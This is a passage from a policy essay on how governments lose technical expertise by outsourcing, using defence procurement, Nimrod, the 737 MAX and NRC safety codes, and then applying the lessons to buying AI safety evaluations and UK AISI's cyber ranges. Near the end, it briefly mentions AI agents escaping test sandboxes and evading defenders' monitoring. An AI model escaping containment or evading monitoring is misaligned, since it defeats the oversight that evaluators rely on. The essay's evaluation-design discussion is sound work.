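The Army knew it lacked the staff to run the programme. Its experts were good at individual vehicles such as tanks, but software would control an estimated 95% of the new force's performance, and the Army had few people who understood software or networks. The team that developed the network had 28 people from the integrator for every one from the Army. Even on vehicles, the ratio was about 15 to one. Some of the Army's people were also contractors.

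The Army and Boeing worked as partners, which made decisions faster but made it harder for the Army to criticise those decisions later. Boeing helped refine the requirements. With the Army's approval, it also kept the job of writing the software that every other part depended on, and a second Boeing unit won a subcontract for the soldiers' screens. A later version of the contract banned Boeing and SAIC from further subcontracts.

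Army leaders normally rely on independent results from the Army's test command to judge whether a weapon works. On Future Combat Systems, however, Boeing led developmental testing, jointly ran the test organisation, and recommended how many prototypes to build. The test command had to rely on Boeing to find and fix problems before the independent trials. Some of the command's members worried that they could not test properly while working so closely with Boeing, and GAO asked whether Boeing was too involved in testing its own work.

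The contract reimbursed Boeing's costs and offered a fee of up to about $2.3 billion. It required Boeing's best efforts, so Boeing could earn the full fee even if the finished system fell short. The Army expected to have paid more than 80% of the costs and offered more than 80% of the fee by the main design review in 2011. GAO pointed out that most cost growth in weapon programmes comes after that review.

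The Army originally expected that a company with no guaranteed role in production would concentrate on good development work. By 2007 it planned to hire Boeing for early production too, and GAO warned that the company could become indispensable. Williamson calls this growing dependence on a chosen supplier the "fundamental transformation". Here it was harder to manage because Boeing had also helped to write the specification.

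*Defense Acquisitions* (Francis, 2009), GAO's testimony to the Senate, reported that only 40% of the programme's critical technologies were close to maturity when development began, although Pentagon policy required all of them to be mature. The estimated software grew from 33 million lines to more than 114 million. The vehicles grew from 19 tons to 29, too heavy for the C-130 transport aircraft on which the Army had based its plans. After six years, the Army had spent about 60% of its development money and reached only the preliminary design stage. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, and Defense News' *30 Years* (2016) estimates that the programme wasted roughly $18 billion.

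### Deepwater

The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, took a similar risk. In June 2002 it hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture led by Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to replace or modernise most of its ships and aircraft. GAO's *Contract Management* (2004) gives the original estimate as $17 billion over 30 years. By 2007 the official figure was $24.2 billion, although some of the increase covered duties that the Coast Guard took on after the September 2001 attacks.

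Deepwater's most embarrassing failure was its plan to lengthen 49 patrol boats from 110 feet to 123 feet. In February 2006 the department's inspector general, Richard Skinner, received a complaint that, according to his memorandum *110'/123' Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007), alleged safety and security weaknesses in the longer boats. In November 2006 the Coast Guard suspended all normal operations of the converted boats. It had already committed about $35 million to the integrator's design for a new cutter, which it put on hold because of doubts about the design.

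GAO had been warning about Deepwater since 2004. It found that the joint teams through which the Coast Guard supervised the contractor were struggling, that the contractor was not accountable enough, and that there was too little competition to control costs. In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would become its own integrator, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). It went back to buying each type of ship and aircraft separately.

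The overall record was more mixed than the patrol boats' record. GAO's *Coast Guard* testimony found that the first delivery was on or ahead of schedule for seven of the ten types of ship and aircraft.

### Taking the work back

In the defence act for 2007, Congress barred an integrator on a major system from having a direct financial interest in building its parts, unless it won that work through a competition or had no control over who was chosen for it. The act for 2008 barred the Pentagon from giving the role to any new company after 1 October 2010, and required it to develop enough skilled staff to do the integrator's work itself. A 2010 law placed similar limits on the Coast Guard.

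In April 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon would convert 11,000 contractor jobs into government ones and hire another 9,000 people for acquisition work by 2015. The acquisition workforce grew from about 126,000 in 2008 to about 153,000 in 2015. The Pentagon had changed how it counted these workers since the 1990s, so the two totals can't be used to work out how much of the earlier loss it recovered. New staff also need time to learn, so an engineer hired in 2010 could not replace one who had left in 1996 with 20 years of experience.

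### Astute

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, studied Britain's Astute submarines for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011). The study is unusually helpful because it describes how the ministry bought submarines both before and after it gave up its expertise.

Until the 1990s, the ministry employed hundreds of engineers and naval architects who drew up the initial designs of its nuclear submarines. As the design authority, it set the technical requirements and approved the design. It also supplied the reactor and much of the equipment, kept about 50 people at the shipyard in Barrow to watch the work, and carried the financial risk. The Vanguard missile submarines, the last class built under this system, stayed within approved budgets, but officials thought the shipyard had made too much profit.

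The ministry wanted a smaller staff and more competition. It abolished its oversight team at the yard and adopted a policy it called "eyes on, hands off", and its specialist corps of naval constructors stopped recruiting. The prime contractor for the new submarines would be the design authority and bear most of the risk under a maximum price. The ministry was also relying on industry for the safety case of its Nimrod patrol aircraft.

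The contract had to appeal to bidders who had never designed a submarine, so the ministry specified what it wanted in great detail. It set 15 high-level requirements and about 13,000 technical ones, some of which conflicted and a few of which specified particular fasteners. The winning bidder, GEC Marconi, had little experience of submarines, although it bought the Barrow yard during the competition. It signed the contract in March 1997 for £2.4 billion, after negotiations had cut the allowance for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million.

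The ministry then reduced its team at the yard to four people. Its contract paid the builder for the amount of pipe, cable and ventilation installed, so the yard installed them before the design was finished and later had to tear some out. The yard was doing what the contract rewarded, which is the kind of problem Hart and colleagues' model describes. The ministry's four people had little chance of spotting it, and there was no overall plan to measure progress against.

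In August 2002 it emerged that the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. RAND doubts that the ministry could have done much even if it had known earlier, because it had signed away the authority to challenge the design.

The maximum price did not protect the ministry, which needed the submarines and had nobody else to build them. When the two sides renegotiated in 2003, the ministry added about £430 million and BAE Systems, which by then owned the yard, absorbed about £250 million. The ministry added another £580 million in 2007, mostly because of inflation and some mistaken assumptions about the yard's schedule. By 2009 the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above its original price, and the first submarine was 57 months late.

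Recovery also required foreign help, so the ministry arranged for about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, to work on the project. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer building methods. One became the project director at Barrow. The ministry increased its own team there to more than 30 people and took back design authority for the fourth submarine onwards. RAND's first advice to future managers is to be an intelligent customer.

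### Did hollowing out cause the failures?

Lost expertise may not explain what went wrong in the four programmes. All four also had immature designs, shifting or confused requirements, or prices that were too low, and any of these can ruin a weapon programme even when the ministry has kept its technical judgement in-house.

The direction of cause is also unclear. The Army hired an integrator because Future Combat Systems was too large and new for its own staff. Programmes with integrators would therefore fail more often than others even if integrators did no harm. GAO thought the programme's difficulties reflected its immaturity and were not necessarily avoidable, although officials could have foreseen many of them by applying the Pentagon's own standards.

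In some cases the government had the right information and ignored it, so more engineers would have added to warnings that decision-makers already had. The Pentagon's independent cost estimate for Future Combat Systems was significantly higher than the Army's, but the Pentagon let the Army use its lower figure in budget requests. In August 2004 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit laboratory that advises the Pentagon, warned that Army staff could not easily be both Boeing's teammates and its customers. In Britain, the price the ministry agreed for the Astute submarines was below its own estimate. RAND describes a push to sign before an election, because people feared a new government might cancel the submarines.

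Governments also make these mistakes when they manage projects themselves. Before Future Combat Systems, the Army often tried to make separately developed weapons work together, usually with poor results, which was one reason it turned to Boeing. The Coast Guard took back control of Deepwater and later started building another ship, the Offshore Patrol Cutter, before its design was stable. GAO (2023) found that the Coast Guard still had no plan to finish developing the crane that launches the cutter's small boats before construction. SatNews' *GAO Report Cites $11 Billion Cost Overruns and Launch Delivery Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the Space Force's main programmes are 32% above their original budgets, more than 20 years after the Air Force stopped using total system performance responsibility on SBIRS.

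Contractors can also do well. GAO's *Space Acquisitions* shows that the Navy's MUOS communications satellites, another Lockheed Martin project, stayed slightly below their original estimate of about $6.5 billion, while the costs of several other satellite programmes grew by more than half. Electric Boat's outsourced work on Astute also succeeded. The ministry bought a skill it knew it lacked from a company that plainly had it, while rebuilding its own team at the yard.

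The Astute submarine programme is the best evidence that the ministry's loss of technical expertise did damage, because the same yard had built the Vanguard class within budget under close supervision. But the yard had lost skills too. Barrow's workforce fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000 in the long gap between the two designs. The cause was a lack of orders, so it would have happened whoever held design authority. The programme's recovery is just as hard to interpret, since the ministry added staff, money and American experts at about the same time.

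Losing in-house expertise made the buyers slow to find technical problems and left them few options once they did, though it probably did little to cause those problems. The Ministry of Defence took more than five years to learn how badly the Astute submarine programme was going, while the contractor spent money on work that it would have to redo. Officials who have a higher cost estimate may still sign a bad contract. But a ministry with experienced people at the yard, and the authority to intervene, would have had a good chance of noticing that pipes were being installed before the drawings were ready.

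During the competition for the Astute submarine contract, the shipyard's bidding team had to work separately from GEC Marconi's, even after GEC bought the yard. When the yard's staff saw the winning bid, they realised that GEC's team did not understand the size of the task and that the contract would be very hard to fulfil. The yard had built nearly all of Britain's nuclear submarines, so its staff could judge the bid on paper. The ministry had employed many people with similar experience a few years earlier.

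### The Pentagon cuts its test office

An agency can also lose its judgement without handing it to a contractor. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's nearest equivalent to a safety institute. Congress created it in 1983, and it reports to lawmakers every year on how major weapon programmes are doing (Breaking Defense, 2025). The armed services run operational tests, which assess whether a weapon is useful in combat rather than whether it meets its specification, and the office checks that the tests are good enough.

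On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work slowing the delivery of weapons. The order reduced the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025). It also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, although managers could ask for exceptions (Cockayne, 2025, Washington Times).

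Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Removing about 50 civil servants could account for only a small part of that, so most of the saving must have come from contractors and other spending. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that opposed the cuts, says contractors had historically filled gaps in the staff's expertise. So in the same week, the order removed most of the in-house experts and the contractors who had covered for them.

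A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and were overseeing some types of weapon that they did not know well. They told GAO that this increased the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with undocumented faults. The office's authorised civilian posts had fallen from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, but the Pentagon had raised the number to 45 by January 2026.

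The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of the cuts. That is about four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with three before the order, and this average does not reflect the mismatch between staff expertise and the programmes' subjects. According to a letter from the office of Senator Warren, a Democratic critic of the cuts, the programmes removed from the list included the Army's new assault aircraft, which is meant to take over part of the Black Hawk helicopter's role. Staff also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster route for buying weapons.

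The cuts also exposed the office's dependence on a supplier. Its test data was in a repository run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, and when the Pentagon stopped work on the support contract, this disrupted the office's access for about two months. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon should have its own repository.

The cut to the test office is a small part of a wider reduction. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included about 48,400 fewer civilian posts than the year before, a cut of 5.9%. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026) notes that the agencies GAO discusses include the two that manage and audit contracts. Their predecessors lost a fifth and a quarter of their staff in the 1990s. In June 2026 the test office was still analysing, at the request of Congress, how many staff its workload required.

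## What happened when regulators relied on someone else's safety analysis?

The Pentagon's test office judges weapons that other people make, but governments sometimes leave the safety judgement to others too. Britain's Ministry of Defence paid a company to show that an ageing patrol aircraft was safe, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the manufacturer of a new airliner check its own work. Fatal crashes followed in both cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also relies on companies to analyse their own reactors, but it pays for its own tools to check their answers.

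### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, and all 14 people on board died when the aircraft exploded. The RAF's inquiry concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a hot air duct. Designers had created this danger in three stages between about 1969 and 1989.

The defence secretary asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out why nobody had dealt with it. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), focuses on the aircraft's safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The ministry's regulations required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002. Nimrod's took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books.

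According to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, identified and assessed the hazards in the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team decided what to do about the remaining hazards in the third. The ministry also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which The Independent reported had once been part of the ministry.

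BAE left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team then assessed the remaining hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash.

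BAE's concealment only partly explains why the ministry missed the problem, because the ministry had BAE's reports. The project team had given the task to a fairly junior person without proper supervision, and it did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was finished, but this did not prompt a proper rethink.

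The Nimrod case is weaker evidence of hollowing out than the Astute submarine case, because noticing that 40% of the entries on a list are still open doesn't take rare engineering skill. Haddon-Cave did blame the ministry's cuts and reorganisations, including a target to reduce logistics costs by 20% in five years, but mainly because they distracted people from safety.

The ministry also made its worst judgement in-house, when its own team rated H73 "Tolerable", which suggests that making is not enough by itself. Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended that the ministry bring safety cases in-house and make them much shorter. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he complained that the ministry's safety cases in general were long documents written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, to justify a conclusion they already had, and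 that auditors checked the process rather than the contents.

In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave told an oil industry conference that organisations that have to outsource should not outsource their thinking. By then the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his *Nimrod Review* (2009). The government set up an independent Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

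### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has to certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry paying passengers. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's ODA unit is a separate group of employees who represent the FAA. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than FAA staff can. Delegating work to them lets the FAA concentrate on the parts that are new or dangerous, provided it knows which parts those are.

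The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so pilots did not know about it. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

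The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation, blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The FAA's supervision of MCAS was fragmented, and even Boeing's chief engineer on the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not report it to the agency.

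The House Transportation Committee called this problem "conflicted representation", according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, had also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

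Democratic staff wrote the House report, but Boeing and the FAA's own defense was almost as damaging as its criticisms. Both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that the rules are inadequate if an aircraft model can comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

Delegation may not deserve all the blame. Flying had become much safer over the previous two decades, while the FAA was delegating a lot of work. If the FAA had done all the certification itself, it would still have depended on Boeing to describe what the software did. But FAA engineers who had analysed MCAS themselves would have had more chances to ask what happened when the sensor failed.

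Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which required an expert panel to review Boeing's delegated unit. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing. The Department of Transportation's inspector general also wanted the FAA to set measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before regaining delegated powers. According to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA had accepted a deadline of 30 September 2025 for this. The letter also mentions continued reports of undue pressure on members of the unit. Yet the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from 1 June 2025.

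The FAA had meanwhile withdrawn Boeing's narrower power to issue airworthiness certificates. These confirm that an individual finished aircraft is safe to fly, whereas a type certificate approves the design. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some again, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. Over eight months, inspectors found similar production quality whoever issued the certificates, and the FAA returned the power to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

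Alternating weeks were a sensible way to test a delegated checker, although Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing Boeing's weeks with its own. They could not show whether Boeing would report a design problem that the FAA had not thought of. The MAX-7, a version of the aircraft that the FAA certified on 3 August 2026 after almost a decade, is better evidence on that question. The FAA carried out or directly reviewed significant work on its flight controls and system safety, and required changes to the flight-control software. The FAA has therefore returned a routine check to Boeing while getting more involved in the design analysis that went wrong before.

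### How the nuclear regulator checks a calculation

Companies and regulators rely on simulation programs, which engineers call codes, to assess reactor safety because they can't test it by letting a reactor melt down. A company that wants to run a reactor, or change its fuel, has to show with its own calculations that the plant would stay within legal limits in an accident. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review those calculations and may also run a confirmatory analysis, which means simulating the same plant and accident with the NRC's own codes.

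The NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* explains how the codes fit together. Suppose a company wants to use a new kind of fuel, and the NRC wants to know what would happen if a pipe broke and the reactor lost its cooling water:

1. SCALE calculates how the fuel produces heat, including the heat it gives off after the reactor shuts down, and supplies data to PARCS, which calculates the reactor's power in each part of the core over time.
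2. FAST calculates the condition of the fuel rods before the accident.
3. TRACE simulates the flow of water and heat during the accident and estimates how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would get. The limit is 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C.
4. For accidents that damage the core, MELCOR estimates how much radioactive material would escape. Another program turns that into radiation doses.

Staff then change the uncertain inputs to see which ones affect the result most. As an invented example, suppose the company calculates a peak of 1,900°F and the NRC gets 2,150°F. Both are below the 2,200°F limit, but the NRC would want to know why they differ by 250 degrees, and whether the company's estimate left out something that could push the true figure over the limit. If the NRC got 1,910°F, its staff could spend their time on other parts of the application.

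The NRC has a legal duty to provide independent analysis, but it also has a practical reason to keep its own codes. New fuels have less experimental data behind them, so any simulation of them is more uncertain, and the NRC considers its own calculations critical to confidence in its reviews. According to the NRC's *Computer Codes*, staff use the codes both to review the companies' codes and to audit particular results. People who regularly run simulations are presumably better at spotting when someone else's looks wrong.

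The NRC owns these tools but doesn't do all the work on them. In 1994 it was already paying Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US government's weapons laboratories, to develop MELCOR (Kmetyk, 1994, *Survey of MELCOR Assessment and Selected Applications*). A private company maintains SNAP, the interface that staff use to work with the codes. The NRC generally lets American utilities, manufacturers and universities use its codes, along with organisations in countries that take part in its research programmes (Information Systems Laboratories, *Obtaining SNAP*). Outsiders can therefore find errors in them. But if a company used the NRC's own code in its application, a confirmatory run would reproduce any mistakes the code had introduced.

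The NRC's *FY2021-23 Planned Research Activities* (2021) gives the research office's 2021 budget as $80.7 million, with $41.5 million for contracts and travel and the rest for 197 staff. Maintaining the TRACE and MELCOR codes accounts for two of the plan's roughly 50 programmes, so the codes cost much less than the total. The office's whole budget was about eight times what the US government spends on its AI testing centre.

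Reactor owners pay for most of this. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* requests $892.3 million, of which the agency would recover $756.2 million in fees from the companies it licenses. It also proposes cutting 196 posts, or 7% of the total, and doing less reactor research. It lists deregulation as a priority, so the NRC, like the Pentagon's test office, could lose some of its capacity to check safety analyses without contracting anything out.

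It's hard to prove how much the codes have improved safety. The NRC describes decades of successful use, but nobody knows how American reactors would have performed if it had only read the companies' calculations. Nimrod and the MAX are also famous because they failed, and no inquiry describes the thousands of delegated checks that went well.

### Methods, reruns and money

| | Nimrod | 737 MAX | US reactors |
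|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the method? | BAE for the first two phases, the ministry for the third | Boeing proposed the certification work and the FAA accepted it | The company for its own analysis, the NRC for the check |
| Who could repeat the analysis? | The ministry and QinetiQ had the reports but did not check them | The FAA, for the parts it knew about | The NRC, and others who can use its codes |
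| Who paid the checker? | The ministry paid QinetiQ | Boeing employed the staff who represented the FAA | Reactor owners, through compulsory fees |

Who paid the reviewers explains less than one might expect. QinetiQ worked for the ministry, not BAE, and still approved reports it hadn't read. The NRC gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but they can't choose another regulator or withhold the fee if they dislike its decisions. Boeing's delegated staff were in the weakest position because they were checking the work of the company that controlled their careers. Three cases can't settle how much payment matters, and experiments that changed how auditors were paid give better evidence.

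Being able to repeat the analysis seems to matter more, if somebody does it. A regulator doing its own calculation has to choose the inputs, and it notices missing information when it does. An FAA engineer who tried to model MCAS would have had to ask how many sensors it used. Someone who only signs a report can avoid asking anything, as QinetiQ did.

Even the NRC's independence has limits. It chooses its own method, but some of the data it uses come from companies with an interest in the result. It works with fuel manufacturers and an industry research institute to get the properties of new materials, and it pays for access to an industry body's equipment failure records.

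### Where AI is different

Two engineers who simulate the same broken pipe are estimating the same temperature and can test their codes against laboratory experiments, but AI testers have no equivalent. If a developer reports that its model cannot break into a certain network and a safety institute's test finds that it can, the institute has found an important error in the report. If the institute can't get the model to break in either, it has confirmed very little, because both testers may have failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

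An AI tester can run the actual system, while the NRC can only simulate a meltdown. With enough access to a model, a safety institute could repeat a developer's test for little more than the cost of computing. It could also change the prompts or scaffolding, much as NRC staff change uncertain inputs.

TRACE is the latest in a long series of reactor codes, and the NRC can spread the cost of improving it over many years of reviews, whereas Zero Energy became outdated almost immediately. The FAA's practice of alternating weeks with Boeing would also not transfer well to AI. Boeing builds dozens of 737s a month, so inspectors have many aircraft to compare, but an AI company releases only a few major models a year.

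The largest difference between AI and industries such as aviation and nuclear power is legal. An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft, and a utility cannot start a reactor, until a regulator approves. The applicant has to hand over its analysis and answer questions because it cannot sell its product without approval. In most places, an AI developer needs no licence to release a model. Even the EU's AI Act does not require the Commission's approval before release.

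Without a licensing duty, a safety institute may have no test results to confirm, because developers choose whether to share them. It also cannot charge developers for the checking. The NRC can withhold a licence until the company explains a 250-degree discrepancy, but an AI company can release a model without answering similar questions from AISI.

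## Which parts of an AI evaluation are riskiest to buy?

A government that tests AI has to decide, as the NRC and the FAA did, which work to leave to others. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine systems for auditing risky industries for guidance. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's supervision of large online platforms.

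They count AI evaluations as audits and divide every audit into three jobs: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They then rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors.

| Factor | Meaning | How Stein and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk uncertainty | How poorly people understand the risk | Length of the international standards, and the share still in draft |
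| Externalities | How badly outsiders could be hurt | The UK government's National Risk Register |
| Verification cost | How hard it is to check a company's claims | How invasive the test procedure is |
| Information sensitivity | How much harm a leak would do | The strictest secrecy rules that apply |
| Skill specificity | How rare the auditor's skills are | Salaries |
| Market concentration | Whether a few firms dominate | An index of market shares |
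| Public salience | How much the public cares | Number of Google News results |

Stein and colleagues call the first four factors "criticality". Where criticality and market concentration were high, public bodies usually did more of the auditing. At nuclear plants, public bodies judge the cybersecurity evidence and help collect it. For radio devices, private auditors do both and the government only supervises them. Stein and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between independence and efficiency. A mistake about a nuclear plant could be catastrophic, while no agency could test every radio device on the market.

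They turn this pattern into three steps:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body should do it or appoint the auditor. A company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could get them efficiently. A large number of audits with little sensitive information favours private firms.
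3. Pick the type of auditor whose strengths fit: a public body, a private auditor that a public body appoints, a private auditor that the company selects, or the company's own staff.

For AI, the risk of buying an evaluation depends partly on how much of the model the test examines. A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, a white-box test examines its internal workings, and a grey-box test falls in between. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests of critical risks. They think this could require hundreds of staff in a country like the US. Private auditors under public supervision could run standard black-box benchmarks and do most audits of a company's security and management.

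Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine systems works, which is a large gap in their method. They assume that a system will work if its auditors suit the conditions in the industry. Their recommendation therefore reflects what other regulators do in similar circumstances, and those regulators may be wrong. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement at every stage, yet the FAA failed to understand MCAS.

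The scores are also little help with AI. On a scale from 1 to 3, Stein and colleagues score advanced AI between 1.7 and 2.86. The bottom of that range is below cybersecurity for power grids (1.86), and the top is above cybersecurity for nuclear plants (2.66), the highest of the nine. So people who already think AI is very dangerous will conclude that governments should do the testing, while others can use the same logic to leave most of it to the market.

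Some of the measurements are odd too. In their appendix, Stein and colleagues rate radio devices high for information sensitivity, for a reason that concerns aircraft electronics, but in the main text they treat the same information as less sensitive. Salary is a particularly poor measure of specificity in Williamson's sense. Machine learning engineers are paid well because many companies want their skills, so those skills keep their value when an engineer changes jobs.

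### Who should write the tests?

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) adapt this logic to developing tests and weigh four routes. In-house work protects secrets and independence but costs a lot and does not help outside testers grow. Contractors bring expertise but take effort to coordinate. Grants let third parties experiment more freely and replicate each other's work, but give the government less control over quality. AI companies' own tests are cheap and use the people who know the models best, but those people have a conflict of interest.

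Thurnherr and colleagues say there are nine criteria for choosing among these routes, but they list only eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the relevant expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and how much it matters that the developer's incentives match the public's. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily a government could verify that the finished test works.

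They apply the criteria in two steps. First, they rule out anyone who lacks the clearances, access, money or skill to develop the test. Then they ask which of the remaining candidates would be quickest and which are independent enough, given how serious the risk is. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a test that did not work.

In one of their worked examples, Thurnherr and colleagues consider a test that uses white-box methods to measure whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon. Developing it may require classified information and deep access to the model, so they conclude that governments should do it in-house. Another example, also about biological weapons, is an uplift study that measures how much a model helps people with information that is already public. Biologists in government and universities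 could work on this without a security clearance, so the paper suggests that governments fund several third parties, and perhaps require AI companies to develop tests that a government could verify.

They reach the same conclusion for black-box tests of cyber misuse, because many security experts work outside government and the testers need no special access to the model. The two biological cases are more useful when compared, because the same danger leads to opposite choices depending on what the test requires.

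I trust the sorting less on cost. Thurnherr and colleagues assume that an uplift study would be fairly cheap because it involves no long technical process. But the experts Stein and colleagues consulted thought each study of people using AI could occupy 10 to 100 staff for a month if the risks turned out to be high.

### Why AISI built its own cyber ranges

AISI did not follow the recommendation on cyber tests. In February 2025, a month after Thurnherr and colleagues published it, Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* why the institute had mostly decided to build ranges from scratch. AISI had been using capture-the-flag challenges because it often had only a short time with a new model and a computer can grade them instantly.

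Many of these challenges were originally competitions for people. That gave AISI a free human baseline, because hundreds of players had already attempted them, but players also post their solutions online, where a model may have learned them. The challenges were unrealistic too:

- They mostly ran on Linux servers, while real company networks also use Windows and other systems.
- An agent only had to find a piece of text. It did not have to get data out of the network or affect any equipment.
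- Every machine could usually see every other, so the agent had little exploring to do and met few false trails.
- Few of them included the monitoring that a real defender would use, so they could not show whether an agent would be caught.

AISI also looked at ready-made cyber ranges. Their biggest market is training people, and a training range often demonstrates one weakness at a time with little to confuse the player. Others suited older kinds of AI, or automated tools that follow fixed procedures. Some range-building software assembles networks automatically from a stock of weaknesses, but this makes it hard to include clues a real attacker would use, such as a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network works. Ghanem suspects that better ranges were scarce partly because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

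AISI ran whole virtual machines on its own servers, which gave it control over the operating systems and network layout. It could have added security features to the simpler container software it already used, but Ghanem thought Windows machines and realistic monitoring would still be difficult that way.

Ghanem was defending their own team's decision, and builders tend to find reasons to build. Still, the objections are concrete and show high specificity, because a range designed to train staff loses much of its value when used to test an AI agent. But the range is specific to its purpose rather than to AISI. Other safety institutes and AI companies also want ranges for testing AI agents, so a supplier could eventually sell one good range to several of them, which would weaken the case for building one in-house.

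A buyer could turn Ghanem's list of faults into a decent specification, because a contract can require Windows machines, separated networks and working monitors. AISI knew to ask for these because it had already run many tests on worse material. That is a reason for a government to make the early versions of a tool itself, even if it plans to buy later ones.

### Seven parts, rated

The table applies the same reasoning to the rest of an evaluation. It uses Williamson's three factors and adds ease of checking, which Hart and colleagues and the study of American cities both suggest is important. Nobody has measured these factors for AI testing, so the ratings are rough judgements.

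| Part | Specificity | Uncertainty | Frequency | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Low if open source and widely used, higher for a private product | Medium: agents keep needing new features | Every test | Easy: run a known model and compare scores |
| Isolation | Low for a simple sandbox, medium for a whole network | High: stronger agents may find new ways out | Every test of an agent | Hard: a sandbox can look secure until an agent escapes |
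| Test content | Low for public questions, high for a realistic range | High: models outgrow it | New content needed often | Medium: experts can try the tasks but need the risk model to judge relevance |
| Elicitation | High: the best methods may fit one model and one task | High: nobody knows a new model's limits | Every major model | Very hard: a low score may mean a weak model or a weak effort |
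| Grading | Low for a hidden flag, medium for an expert rubric | Medium: new kinds of answer need new rubrics | Every test | Fairly easy: people can mark a sample again |
| Human baselines | Low: many organisations can recruit and test people | Low: human skills change slowly | About once per test | Medium: scores do not show how hard people tried |
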